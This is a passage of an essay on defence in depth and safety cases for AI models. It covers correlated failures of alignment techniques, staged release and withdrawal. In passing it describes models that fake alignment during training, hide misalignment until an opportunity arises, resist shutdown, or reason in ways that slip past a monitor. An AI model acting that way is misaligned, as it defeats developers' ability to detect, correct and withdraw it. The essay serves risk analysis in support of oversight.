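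Overlap is useful partly because individual checks are unreliable. On average, four of the 15 checks could have detected each of the potentially serious incidents. If each check works 60% of the time and they fail independently, an error that four checks can detect has a 2.6% chance of getting past them all, compared with 40% for an error that only one can detect. Four checks will miss more errors than this if the people doing them are tired and each assumes that someone else has looked carefully.

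### When a second argument lowers confidence

A developer can also support the same claim with two separate arguments, or "legs". If one leg depends on tests and the other on a mathematical proof, a flaw in the tests need not affect the proof. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this for a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The testing leg depends on an "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each test result is correct. The proof leg shows that the system meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

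In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, which is too low because the legs aren't independent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, since people often use the same document to decide what counts as a correct result. In another example with different beliefs, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the proof lowers it only to 6.2%.

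A second leg can even lower confidence. In a third example, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. After 10,006 tests without a failure, this rises to 99.96%. A successful proof alone would have raised it to 96.6%. But when the expert learns of both, confidence is only 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

This can be rational given the expert's prior beliefs. The expert thought there was only about a 1% chance that the system was perfect, and expected the proof to fail for almost any imperfect system if the specification was right. In the model, the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore much more likely with a wrong specification, so it raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification probably means a wrong oracle, which also makes the 10,006 successful tests less convincing.

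Littlewood and Wright found such cases by searching for them, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The assumption that a proof always succeeds against a wrong specification is deliberately pessimistic. Still, safety case reviewers have good reason to be suspicious of a result that seems too good. If a model that usually fails a tenth of its safety tests passes them all, the software that scores the tests may have stopped working. The model would then also pass a second set of tests scored by the same software, so the second set would add almost no evidence that the model is safe.

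### Whether AI safety techniques fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked to what extent methods for making AI models safe would fail under the same conditions. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They then checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

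Three of the cheapest techniques had almost the same weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses an AI's ratings instead, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's judgement, all three could fail if:

- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's goals
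- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely
- judging an answer is no easier than producing it
- a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations

A developer that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Dung and Mai found that two other techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. In their table, only the last condition on the list defeats both, and it affects six of the seven techniques. But they knew of no leading model trained with debate, so debate was untested in practice.

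Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the text and table are inconsistent on some entries for two techniques. More importantly, the table records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely that condition is. Two techniques that share five weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of occurring, are a safer pair than two that share a single weakness with a 20% chance. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from training.

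Critics of this approach object that it treats failures as accidents. An intelligent adversary, whether a criminal or a misaligned model, can look for a way to defeat several layers at once, including layers that would otherwise almost never fail together. This is a strong objection to using past correlations to estimate the risk from such an adversary, but a weaker one to looking for shared conditions, because the adversary would look for them too. For instance, Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about the internet would also have fooled Anthropic's new monitor, although nobody had designed the reasoning to do that.

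### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users first and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong. Real use tests all the links at once, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one is weak.

How much the developer learns depends on the size of the stages. Suppose 1,000 customers use the coding assistant for a month without a serious incident. Like the Nimrod's clean record, this doesn't rule out a high rate. The true average could still be almost three incidents a month. The developer could then face up to 30 incidents in the next month if it expands to 10,000 customers, or up to six if it expands to 2,000.

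Small steps therefore limit the damage from a surprise. But even if the developer adds no customers, it could face nearly three incidents in the next month. That is tolerable if the incidents are defaced websites, but not if they are attacks that shut down hospitals.

Early-warning signs can make a small stage more informative. If there are about 100 failed or minor attacks for every serious one, a stage with only a 5% chance of including a serious attack will almost certainly include a few failed or minor ones. Extra layers of defence can help produce such signs. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* points out that a layer that is unlikely to stop an attacker may still delay them and alert the defenders.

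Minor failures warn of serious ones only if both have the same causes. A misaligned model that waits for a good opportunity, or a criminal who practises on a private copy, may give no sign. People can also get used to a warning, as NASA did with damaged O-rings and falling foam. Before release, the developer should write down which signs will make it stop adding customers, and who has the authority to decide this. Otherwise it will have to decide what counts as a warning when stopping has become expensive.

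### Withdrawing a system

The developer also needs a safe response to a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 also compared two programs that controlled the flaps and slats on its wings. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures. Neither system had to work out which program was wrong, but both systems could react only to a disagreement, so a mistake that both programs made would have gone unnoticed.

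For an AI model, the safe state might be an older model, a version without access to other software, or no service at all. Dung and Mai recommend keeping other training methods in reserve in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious. A model that resists shutdown would prevent its own withdrawal, so a developer shouldn't rely on its cooperation to switch it off.

Withdrawing a system prevents harm only if the developer can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. A developer that needs a day to do this can interrupt a criminal campaign that lasts for weeks, but would have been too slow to stop Knight Capital's faulty trading code, which did its damage in 45 minutes. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers grow to depend on the system. A sudden shutdown may harm a hospital that has rebuilt its records around an AI assistant. Rare failures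 are most likely to appear at this stage, when the system has many users.

Staged release, warning signs and withdrawal can largely replace prediction when harm is visible, fairly small, slow to spread and repairable. They can't replace it when the first failure may be catastrophic, happens faster than anyone can respond, or can't be undone, as when medical records are stolen and switching off the assistant won't retrieve them.

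For harms like these, the developer has to rely on layers that are in place before launch, and it still has to predict what could defeat them all at once. It can start by checking what each backup has in common with the argument it is supposed to protect. In the coding assistant's case, both may depend on the customer's account, so the developer can require a physical security key for every login from the first day.
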